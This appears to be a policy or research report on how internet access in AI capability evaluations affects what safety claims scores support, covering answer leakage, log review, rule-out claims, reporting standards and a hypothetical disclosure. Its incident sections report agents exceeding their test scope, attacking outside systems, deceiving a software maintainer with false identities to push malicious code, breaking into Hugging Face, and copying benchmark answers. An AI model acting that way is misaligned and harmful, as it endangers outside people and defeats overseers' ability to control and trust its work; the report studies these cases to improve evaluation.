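Limiting search results to pages from before a cutoff date can leak later information even if every page is old. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that Google does not use its 2022 search algorithm when somebody asks for results from 2022. Later knowledge can therefore affect which old pages rank highest. Searching a saved copy of the web with a simple method, or one as old as the copy, would avoid this. El Lahib and colleagues also recommend saved copies but did not test them.

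### Open internet with monitoring

The loosest option is to let the agent use the whole internet and review what it did afterward. This is the most realistic setting for many tasks, but the accuracy of the score depends on the review. AISI acknowledges that checking its logs for cheating delays its results. The review may correct the score, but it can't prevent the agent from attacking someone during the run.

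In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks with internet access on and misuse filters off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions that affected or targeted outside people or systems. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from the actions, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

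These counts are a poor guide to how often a model would behave this way. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents found and reused material it had left online. Mythos 5 also had more runs than GPT-5.6 Sol, 43 compared with 35.

AISI had deliberately left the internet open, so no agent had to escape from a sandbox. The prompt listed the networks that agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task seem impossible without going outside its scope. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

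The agents' unsanctioned activity began on July 25. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour. The team found it through general security monitoring, not a system designed to watch the test. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also adding tighter network controls, real-time monitoring and checks that tasks have an intended solution.

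### CAISI's advice on cheating

CAISI advises evaluators to set the access rule for each kind of task by weighing the legitimate uses of the internet against the risk of cheating. It now runs coding tests fully offline but allows package installation and access to approved sites in its cyber tests. It also recommends removing leaked solutions from the workspace, preventing agents from editing files used in scoring, and adding hidden tests that a hard-coded answer would fail.

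The prompt should state every rule that evaluators intend to enforce, and no others. If a rule is vague, the score may partly measure how a model interprets it. If a rule is too strict, the model can't use methods that would be available in practice. Evaluators must also enforce the rules, or models that ignore them will gain an advantage. If violations are occasional, evaluators can discard them by hand. If there are many, a language model can mark them as failures.

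CAISI recommends reviewing logs to detect cheating, as it did itself. The models it used as reviewers worked better when they had the intended solution and examples of acceptable and unacceptable behavior. CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, because people could discard false alarms but might never see the cases that a lenient reviewer missed.

This advice, which CAISI published in late 2025, is mainly about protecting the score. To protect outsiders, someone has to notice and stop an agent during the test. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning behavior. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work.

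### How much realism is worth the risk?

AISI argues that an attacker would have open internet access, so a test that restricts it may understate what a model can do. Evaluators had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models, and AISI admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Willison (2026), a software blogger, was surprised that AISI had no network restrictions. Because the filters were also off, the attacks on real targets did not surprise Willison.

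The timing supports Willison's criticism. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, and Anthropic paused its cyber tests on July 23 after finding possible internet access in its logs. AISI's agents began acting outside their scope two days later. By then AISI had good reason to expect that agents might attack systems outside the test, though it may not have expected them to deceive real people.

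Tight limits on internet access probably reduce the realism of hacking tests less than one would expect from the argument for open access. CAISI's agents used the internet mostly to install packages, which a mirror can provide, and browsing rarely helped gpt-oss with hacking. Both findings come from 2025 models, so newer agents may make better use of the web. Browsing helped more in biology, but biology questions mostly require reading, and an agent can read saved pages without being able to contact anyone.

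Letting agents read web pages without acting on live sites would remove much of the risk. In the AISI incident, the agents created accounts, sent messages and submitted code. An agent that could only search a large saved copy of the web, with no connection to live sites, could do none of these things. A list of allowed sites would be less reliable, because it could easily include GitHub as a source of tools, and the most serious attack took place there. Evaluators who used such a list would also have to block logins and uploads.

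Evaluators can't use saved pages to test whether an agent could deceive a maintainer or exploit a live service, which some real attacks require. They can test these abilities with simulated people and companies, but an agent may behave differently if it recognizes the simulation, and simulated people may be easier or harder to fool than real ones. The Hugging Face break-in was stronger evidence of real hacking ability than a simulated attack would have been, but evaluators can't deliberately gather such evidence from organizations that have not agreed to take part.

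## Which access setting supports which safety claim

How much access a test should allow depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. To rule out a capability, the evaluator must give the model at least the access a realistic attacker would have and work hard to bring out its ability. To show that a model has a capability, the evaluator must ensure that the model could not have succeeded through an unintended shortcut.

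### Why rule-out claims need an attacker's access

A rule-out claim has to hold for the most dangerous setup an attacker could put together, but a closed-book test covers one of the weakest. A model that scores 10% closed-book might score 15% or 80% with a search engine, and there is no way to tell which from the closed-book score alone. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* seemed ignorant in closed-book tests, but not when they were given the right abstract.

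*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes a full rule-out argument for hacking. The developer first describes a specific risk, such as a technical nonexpert using the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It then chooses tasks that the model would have to do well on to be much help to that person. To set the passing score, it needs to know how nonexperts and cybersecurity apprentices do on the same tasks with only internet search. The claim holds if the model can't raise a nonexpert to an apprentice's level, even after evaluators have added tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little improvement.

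The amount of effort should depend on the attacker. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's code of practice commits the developers who sign it to match likely misusers' skill at drawing out a model's abilities, and to match the tools the model is likely to have in normal use. No evaluator can fully match the best-resourced attackers. For example, a government might fine-tune a model on a private collection of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the danger threshold low enough to leave a margin for this shortfall.

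They also suggest testing the least demanding routes to harm first, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. That is reasonable if the harder routes require everything the easy ones do. It is less convincing for experts, who may need a model for only one difficult step. A model might save them weeks of work even if it can't turn a novice into an apprentice.

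### When an inflated score is the safer mistake

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can solve 30 of 100 hacking tasks. With tools, the model passes 28, but it copied nine of those solutions from the web. If the test was otherwise thorough, the developer can still rule out that level of capability, because discounting the copies could only lower the score. The 28 passes would not show that the model can solve a quarter of such tasks itself, because only 19 of them count as evidence for that claim.

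If the model had passed 35 tasks, nine of them by copying, the developer could not rule out the capability without a rerun. Treating the model as dangerous until then might delay a harmless product, but that is usually a smaller mistake than releasing a dangerous one.

Inflated scores no longer err on the side of caution when a safety claim compares two models. The EU code lets developers skip independent external evaluation of a model if its relevant benchmark scores are no higher than those of an accepted reference model and nothing else suggests more risk. If the reference model copied answers and the newer model did not, the newer model could score lower while being more capable. This could easily happen, since Luo and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited SWE-Bench Pro far more often than its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

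### Showing that a model has a capability

Claims that a model can do something need less elicitation, since a few genuine successes are enough, but it is hard to know whether a success is genuine. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, addressed this by using flaws that had no public advisory or fix, so an agent could not have looked up the solution. Some were flaws they had reported privately that were still unpatched.

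Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 on the attack tasks and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 averaged 0.59, on a scale from 0 to 1 with partial credit. This is good evidence that both can attack flaws nobody has written about. It is weaker evidence that they could find such flaws on their own, because the researchers chose software they knew was vulnerable and sometimes told the agent where in the code to look.

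GPT-5.6 Sol averaged only 0.13, but that score would be a poor basis for a rule-out claim. Heldt and colleagues gave each agent three hours. The agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal model had days and worked alongside hundreds of others. The internal model may have carried out most of the break-in, but a three-hour test of one agent doesn't measure what hundreds of agents can do over days.

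### Looking up a published exploit

A test that bans public exploits can't rule out attacks on organizations that are slow to update, because real attackers routinely download exploit code for known flaws and run it against unpatched servers. According to *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), most real breaches involve stolen passwords, configuration mistakes, phishing or unpatched flaws. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that attackers now exploit half of the flaws they use within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 days a year earlier.

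A run in which the model downloads and uses existing exploit code is no evidence that it can discover a flaw, or exploit one that has no existing code. The run may not show much uplift either, because a person could have downloaded the code without the model. The model provides more uplift if the code needs adapting to the target, or if the attacker wants to try it on thousands of servers.

An evaluator who wants to make both claims needs two scores, one with public exploits allowed and one on targets that have no public exploits. An average of the two scores would not support either claim.

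### Matching claims to settings

The table treats each claim as a positive one. A developer that wants to deny a claim needs the evidence in the last column.

| Claim about the model | Setting that tests it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It holds hazardous knowledge | Closed-book test with unpublished questions and refusals removed | Scores near chance, even after training meant to draw out what the model already knows |
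| It can find and assemble that knowledge | Retrieval-augmented test with the test's own answers removed from the sources | Failure on questions that need several documents, when the documents are available and the search tool works |
| It can act alone | Tool-enabled test without human help, on targets that have no published solution | Failure with an attacker's tools, budget, fine-tuning and number of tries |
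| It helps a novice | Uplift trial comparing novices who have the model and the internet with novices who have only the internet | A trial precise enough to exclude any gain large enough to matter |
| It adds danger beyond the internet | The same comparison for every relevant kind of attacker, including experts | People without the model do as well, as quickly and as cheaply |

The last column doesn't list copied solutions because a copied solution only removes one piece of evidence for a capability, without refuting any claim. The model may still have the capability.

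A result that supports the claim in one row often can't support the claim in another. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives an example from the design of plasmids, small circles of DNA used in genetic engineering. With web search and biology software, models could find the necessary sequences even when the instructions did not name them, but they struggled to put the sequences together in the right order. A test of retrieval alone would have overstated how useful the models were.

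The gap between what a model can do alone and how much it can help a novice is probably smaller in hacking than in biology. Goemans and colleagues point out that someone with technical skills could build an agent that is more capable than they would be using the model through chat. If they share the agent, someone with much less skill may be able to run it. A good tool-enabled test can therefore reveal a lot about uplift in hacking, while a trial in which novices only chat with a model might miss most of the danger. In biology, somebody still has to do the laboratory work, so even an excellent agent score doesn't establish how much the model would help a novice.

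### Do scores predict anything outside the test?

All of these settings use a test as a stand-in for something else, so it matters whether scores track real outcomes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of commonsense tests, calls this criterion validity, meaning that differences between models on a benchmark match differences in a relevant outcome outside it. It says the relationship between academic benchmark scores and practical usefulness is relatively unmapped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that benchmarks often fail to predict real-world performance.

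Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested whether different measures of danger at least agree with one another. They gave 12 commercial models three kinds of test in chemistry and biology:

- **Knowledge:** 3,773 multiple-choice questions.
- **Resistance:** 298 scenarios in which an AI agent pressed the model for harmful help over five rounds.
- **Severity:** 200 open-ended requests, with another model rating how usable the answers would be to an attacker. Only answers in which the model complied counted.

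| Pair of measures | Rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and resistance | 0.557 | 0.02 to 0.88 |
| Knowledge and severity | 0.469 | −0.22 to 0.85 |
| Resistance and severity | 0.326 | −0.28 to 0.78 |

These correlations are weak to moderate, and none is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With only 12 models, the true values could be anywhere from about zero to very strong. In the first correlation, models that knew more tended to resist pressure more, so a prediction that models with high knowledge scores would give in would, if anything, have been wrong.

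Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge scores, but Opus 4 scored 89.9 out of 100 for resistance and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.2. Much of that gap may come from filtering by Anthropic's service rather than from the model. Opus 4 returned no text in 68% of turns, and Jin and colleagues counted empty replies as refusals. In the 76 scenarios where it always replied, Opus 4 scored 69.4. Those scenarios may differ from the rest in other ways, so 69.4 is a rough estimate of how it would score without the filter. Two newer Claude models scored above 98 even when nothing was blocked.

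FUSE is good evidence that a developer shouldn't report one of these measures as if it covered the others. It can't show which of them best predicts harm, because none is a real-world outcome. It also doesn't compare access settings, because the models had no tools in the chemistry and biology tests. A small hacking pilot included tools, but only for three older models. All three scored above 98% on multiple-choice questions, while their resistance scores ranged from 31.6 to 61.2. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of four agent-safety benchmarks, similarly found that a combined score from knowledge tests correlated with how often agents completed tasks, but not consistently with safety.

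In biology, AISI found that nonexperts who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with nonexperts who had only the internet. But the large laboratory trial of novices found no clear increase in finished work from AI use. The two studies used different people and tasks, so they don't measure the correlation between written and laboratory results, but they are a reason not to treat a good written protocol as a completed experiment.

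### Cyber scores and real flaws

*CyberGym* provides the most direct comparison in hacking. It also sent agents to look for unknown flaws in the current versions of 431 open-source projects.

| | Known flaws reproduced from a description | Unknown flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | About 9% | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 22 |

GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4.1 on CyberGym and also found more new flaws, and the developers conclude that the benchmark is a reliable proxy for real-world hacking ability. Two models are far too few to support that, because a benchmark that measured nothing relevant would still put them in the right order half the time. The search for new flaws also involved the same general kind of software as the benchmark and the same kind of flaw, memory errors that crash a program, so it would provide little evidence about phishing or stolen passwords even with 20 models. GPT-4.1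 also found three flaws that GPT-5 missed, despite its lower benchmark score.

Finding a flaw also doesn't mean attackers will use it. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 1,061 flaws found with AI assistance and confirmed real attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its program for finding flaws in other organizations' software. Only 126 had entries in the public catalog of flaws, and attackers had exploited one.

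These numbers are evidence that a raw count of AI findings greatly overstates the immediate danger, but not that AI-assisted hacking is rare. They mostly cover flaws that defenders found and reported. An attacker who finds a flaw with a model has good reason to keep it secret, and the victim usually can't tell whether a model was involved.

More realistic tests help, but they also have limits. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) argues that capture-the-flag tasks only weakly reflect real break-ins, in which an agent has to explore a messy target, decide where to focus and recognize which leads are worthless. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to capture and would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to capture it, succeeding in three of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's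 offensive capabilities and limits*. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model can attack small, poorly defended networks once it has a way in, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

No public study appears to have compared a reasonable number of models to see whether those with higher cyber scores do better in real attacks. For biological weapons, such a study may never be possible, because attacks are very rare and nobody could ethically stage one. Rule-out claims in both fields therefore depend on an argument that the test tasks resemble the real ones, and that argument could be wrong even if every score is accurate.

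### How a true claim can lapse

A rule-out claim can be true at release and false six months later. *Safety Cases* (2024), which describes several ways to argue that an AI system is safe, explicitly requires the model to remain incapable as it learns or as people modify it during deployment.

Better tools can cause the condition to fail. AISI used a software repair benchmark to compare the best models running on basic agent software with the best agents built by outside developers. In late 2024, when the gap was largest, the outside software raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap has since narrowed, possibly because the benchmark became too easy, so a developer can't assume that a particular margin will be large enough.

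The developer may also update the model without changing its name. When AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, the model captured the network The Last Ones in six of 10 attempts, up from three with the earlier version. Chance could explain that difference, but the later version also captured a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Anyone who had used the earlier version's results to claim that Mythos Preview couldn't do this would have had to withdraw the claim.

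A model that can search the web can become more dangerous even if the model and its tools stay the same. Each newly published exploit gives it another attack to copy, and a new scientific review might bring together facts that the model had failed to assemble itself. A closed-book result doesn't change in this way, which makes it easier to repeat but less relevant to what a user could do on a given day.

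Under the EU code, developers must update their safety justification if new tools, further training or more computation materially change what a model can do. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the update before releasing the change. For their most capable models, they must also provide an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. These rules work best for changes that the developer makes or hears about, and can do little about an attacker's private agent software. A developer also can't recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so a rule-out claim for such a model needs a larger margin to remain true when people use it with tools that don't exist yet.

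Some safety claims rest on safeguards preventing misuse, not on the model being incapable. The right test for such a claim keeps the safeguards on and has testers try hard to get around them. That test can't support a rule-out claim, which has to hold with no safeguards at all. A safeguard claim can also stop being true as soon as somebody publishes a way around the safeguards. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, although of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other.

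Claims that a model adds little danger can fail more gradually, as small increases accumulate. Suppose each of five successive models adds two successful attacks per 100 attempts, compared with the models people already have. Each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but together the five models would have added 10 successful attacks per 100 attempts. Evaluators need to keep at least one comparison group that has the internet but no AI to detect this total.

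## Reporting access conditions

A developer might report that its model solved 25% of a set of hacking tasks and conclude that the model isn't dangerous. Whether that follows depends on the access rule and on how the evaluator checked the results. Readers need most of these details:

| What to report | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Tools, and the limits on each | Whether "web access" meant two searches or free browsing |
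| Sources, their dates and any blocked sites | Whether the model could have found the answer, or copied it |
| Network settings | Whether the agent could reach anything outside its workspace |
| Limits on time, tokens and attempts | Whether the score is for one try or the best of ten |
| Safeguards on or off, and the number of refusals | Whether a low score reflects inability or refusal |
| What the prompt revealed | Whether the model had to find a flaw or only exploit it |
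| The human group's time and resources | Whether the people had the same access as the model |
| How evaluators checked the logs | How many copied solutions remain in the score |
| Scores with and without access | How much of the result depends on the access |

Most rows describe choices the evaluator has already made, so reporting them takes only a few sentences. Reporting scores with and without access takes more work because the evaluator has to run the test twice.

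### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability. It has 28 criteria for the model reports (also called system cards) that developers publish with new models. The researchers consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. A report gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for giving further details. The details have to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

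Three of the criteria cover elicitation. The report must identify the model version tested, the safeguards that were active and any attempts to get around them. It must also describe the prompts and list any agent software and tools, such as web search. For full credit, it must state the time or token limits as well. McCaslin and colleagues give sample text that is much more useful than the label "with tools". In it, an invented developer lets its model search PubMed and two other scientific databases, and allows 16,384 tokens and 120 seconds per response.

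Another criterion requires the report to give results for major changes to the test setup, such as different tools or safeguards, or to state that none were tested. In the sample text, a score rises from 47.3% to 52.6% with better agent software, and to 63.7% with a larger budget and the best of five tries. This criterion comes closest to requiring a comparison of results with and without access, but a developer that ran no such comparison can still get full credit by explaining why.

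For human baselines, the report must state how much time people had and what they could use, including the internet. For full credit, it must also state how much time they actually spent and how the evaluator motivated them. McCaslin and colleagues point out that people who lack time or tools will score too low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Zhang and colleagues' uplift trial had this problem, because the experts had much less time per question than the novices.

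The criterion on falsification requires the developer to state what results would have changed its conclusion. The invented developer would have raised its model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions had been met. One condition was an uplift of at least 30 percentage points for novices. The developer had shared these conditions with the British and American government institutes before testing. For full credit, a report must state whether the developer committed to its conditions in advance, though a developer that did not can apparently still get full credit by saying so.

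None of STREAM's criteria requires a developer to name blocked sites or check logs for copied answers. A report on a search-enabled test could therefore meet every applicable criterion without revealing that the model had found the answer key. A high STREAM score also doesn't mean the test was good. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe, since a report can fully describe a badly flawed test.

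### Three model reports compared

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently graded most of the tests in each report, though only one made the first assessment of Gemini's. All three researchers then settled disagreements and invited the companies to comment.

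The count was 23 criteria instead of 28 because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. The Claude report fully or partly met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any one test, and the Gemini report at most five of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for a test on laboratory protocols but only eight of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk.

The developers could improve their reports by copying one another. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the minimum for at least one test, and for eight of those a report earned full credit. No report met the minimum for the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in enough detail and stating what would have falsified the conclusion. The missing elicitation details matter most here because they include much of the access rule.

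A test condition can hide a difference between models. In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI stated in the report that this variant had one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later used its harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling.

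Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. They acknowledge that the virology comparison is uneven because the experts took a harder version of the test than Gemini did. A human baseline can therefore mislead readers unless the report also describes the conditions of the human test.

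All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might grade some criteria differently. They also chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so the typical report was probably less informative. The reports predate STREAM, so the scores don't show whether the standard has changed anything.

Disclosure of access conditions still varied in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the tools, limits and log checks behind its Humanity's Last Exam scores. OpenAI's BrowseComp results for GPT-6 Astra, however, lack a closed-book score, and Meta's report on CWM gives only one score per model on WMDP-Bio. These examples involve different tests, so they aren't a basis for ranking the three developers on openness.

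### Official guidance

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reports that an appendix to the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer has to show that the score reflects the model's ability and not a flaw in the test, that the result holds under real conditions, and that somebody else could repeat it. Nobody can repeat a test without knowing its access rule, so a developer that meets these requirements should already have most of the records a reader needs.

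In the United States, CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a draft guide to benchmark testing in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide, NIST AI 800-2, as voluntary and preliminary. The guide covers agents as well as plain language models. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that CAISI treats internet access as an especially important choice because it can let answers leak into the test. The draft also recommends reporting statistical uncertainty and limiting claims to what the benchmark covers. The comment period closed on March 31, but the international network's guidance, completed in July, still linked to this first draft.

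The NIST AI 800-2 draft encourages evaluators to consider publishing results for individual tasks, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that transcripts are a prerequisite for evaluating an agent's safety, since a final score doesn't show whether the agent broke rules along the way. The comment also recommends reporting how much results vary between runs. In a Princeton study that ran each task five times on 14 models, agents often succeeded on one run and failed on another under identical conditions. A developer that reports a single failed run as evidence that an agent can't do a task could therefore be wrong.

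Guidance from the international network, which brings together government institutes from nine countries and the EU, is more specific about records. Evaluators should document whether safeguards were on and why, any attempts to bypass them, and the settings they tried and rejected. They should tune prompts on tasks that don't count toward the final score and keep complete logs, including those of any model that graded the answers.

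The guidance does not cover agent tests or uplift trials, which raise many of the hardest questions about access, and refers readers to other documents for both. Official advice on uplift may follow, since NIST opened a draft on the subject for comment on November 24 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that in August the White House finished a framework for testing advanced models but did not release the document or the metrics. If a developer cites a good result under that framework, outsiders will need to know the access rule to judge what the result means.

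### Contamination results beside the score

Han and colleagues recommend that developers of search agents report their filters, how they checked for contamination, and the score after addressing it. They favor several layers of checks. An evaluator can search the retrieved pages for the exact text of test questions, then have a language model or a person read the agent's logs for copying that the search missed.

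A report should give the share of runs with a leak, the accuracy on those runs before and after blocking, and the corrected total. The share alone isn't enough, because some agents rely on leaks much more than others, as Pang and colleagues found on BrowseComp.

Published logs also let outsiders find problems that the evaluator missed. CAISI cites SWE-bench, whose maintainers host the logs of the agents on its leaderboard. After somebody discovered that agents could read future fixes in the git history, others used those logs to check how much the leak had affected the rankings.

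### A sample disclosure

The disclosure below is for a hypothetical hacking test called Breakwater. The developer wants to claim that its model is worse at exploiting newly disclosed flaws than a security apprentice who can use the web but not AI.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can solve fewer tasks than the apprentices, who solved 35% |
| What would refute it | A 95% confidence interval for solves without copying that reaches 35%; an outside reviewer received this rule before testing |
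| Tasks | 200 server programs in a sandbox, each with one flaw disclosed between July and September 2026, after the model's training data ends |
| Model and safeguards | Release version, with extra training to remove refusals; misuse filters off; no refusals |
| Prompt | Names the program and states that it has a flaw, without describing the flaw; forbids the use of published exploit code |
| Tools | Command line, Python, web search and a page reader; evaluators tuned the agent software on 40 other tasks |
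| Network | Live web from October 5 to 9, 2026, for reading only; 60 blocked sites, whose names the reviewer has |
| Budget | One attempt per task, with up to four hours and 5 million tokens |
| Human group | 20 apprentices with 10 tasks each; four hours per task, the same web access and no AI |
| Log review | Two language models read every log, and people checked every pass |
| Pass rate | 45% (90 of 200; 95% interval 38% to 52%) |
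| Solve rate | 25% (50 of 200; 95% interval 19% to 31%); the other 40 passes copied published exploits |
| Rerun of the 40 copied tasks | 30 solved without copying, after evaluators blocked the pages with the exploits |
| No-network score | 22% (44 of 200; 95% interval 16% to 28%), with a local software mirror |
| Conclusion | The claim fails |

If the developer left out the rerun, the claim would seem to hold. A reader would see a solve rate of 25% with an upper limit of 31%, still below the apprentices' 35%. The no-network score of 22% would appear to confirm the claim, and the high pass rate would look like the result of copying.

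With the rerun, the model has solved 80 of the 200 tasks (40%) without copying. This is higher than the apprentices' score, so the developer can't rule out that the model is at least as good as they are. The rerun may slightly overstate the model's score, because it gave a second chance to any agent that had looked up an exploit after failing on its own. But eight solves in the rerun would have been enough to refute the claim, since they would have brought the total to 58 out of 200, and the interval for that result reaches 35%. The claim would hold only if at least 23 of the rerun's 30 solves were due to the second chance.

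The no-network score alone would have led an evaluator to conclude wrongly that the model was weaker than an apprentice. The difference between 22% and 40% suggests that the model made good use of manuals and other legitimate pages, which a real attacker would also have.

A reader also needs to know which tools and sources the apprentices could use. If they had worked offline, their 35% would probably understate what an apprentice can do with the web, and the model would look more dangerous by comparison than it is.

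### Security, leaks and cost

Developers have reasons to withhold some details of access conditions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from an industry association of AI developers, proposes three tiers of reporting to balance openness against the risks that a report could contain information that helps an attacker or draw attackers' attention to a promising method.

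These risks justify withholding a few details, such as the prompts that got past a model's safeguards or the name of a pathogen in a test question, but they are a weak reason to withhold the number of attempts or whether the agent had a browser. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent reviewer, such as a government institute, and printing the reviewer's statement in the report. Their standard doesn't penalize a developer that does this. They also show how to censor an example question while conveying how difficult it is and how long the answer needs to be.

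A confidential review is only as useful as the reviewer's statement about it. Readers still have to trust the reviewer's judgment, but a list of what the reviewer checked tells them what that judgment covers, which a statement like "the elicitation was adequate" does not. The reviewer also needs to be free to disagree in public. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk before release, has published a report on GPT-5.5 independently of OpenAI.

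Developers also worry that publishing test material, including full logs, will spoil the test. CAISI suggests releasing logs for a representative subset of tasks, which keeps the rest private. For commercial agents, Han and colleagues suggest summaries of the logs. A list of blocked pages can reveal where to find the answers, so in the Breakwater example the developer publishes only the number of blocked sites and gives the names to the reviewer.

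Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes a NIST program, launched in July, that tests models on data they should not have seen, beginning with image analysis. Using unseen data makes copied answers less likely, but readers would still need to know what tools the models had, how many tries they got and whether their safeguards were on.

Cost is a stronger objection to new tests than to reporting. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to all their criteria, and many took only a few sentences. Extra runs cost money, particularly when an agent works for hours on each task. In the Breakwater example, the no-network test raises the number of model runs from 200 to 400, but the rerun that changed the conclusion adds only 40. An evaluator with a small budget could start with the copied tasks and run the no-network test on a random sample.

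The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers it an open question which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize. For rule-out claims, they should prioritize whatever could most easily reverse the conclusion. When the danger threshold lies between the solve rate and the pass rate, as in Breakwater, that could mean rerunning the copied tasks.

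Release deadlines make this harder because people may have only days to interpret the results. Under one STREAM criterion, the developer reports how long its safety team had to consider the results before release. A developer without time for a rerun can still report how many solutions the model copied and state that it has not rerun those tasks. It should then either delay the rule-out claim or assume the model can solve the tasks whose solutions it copied.
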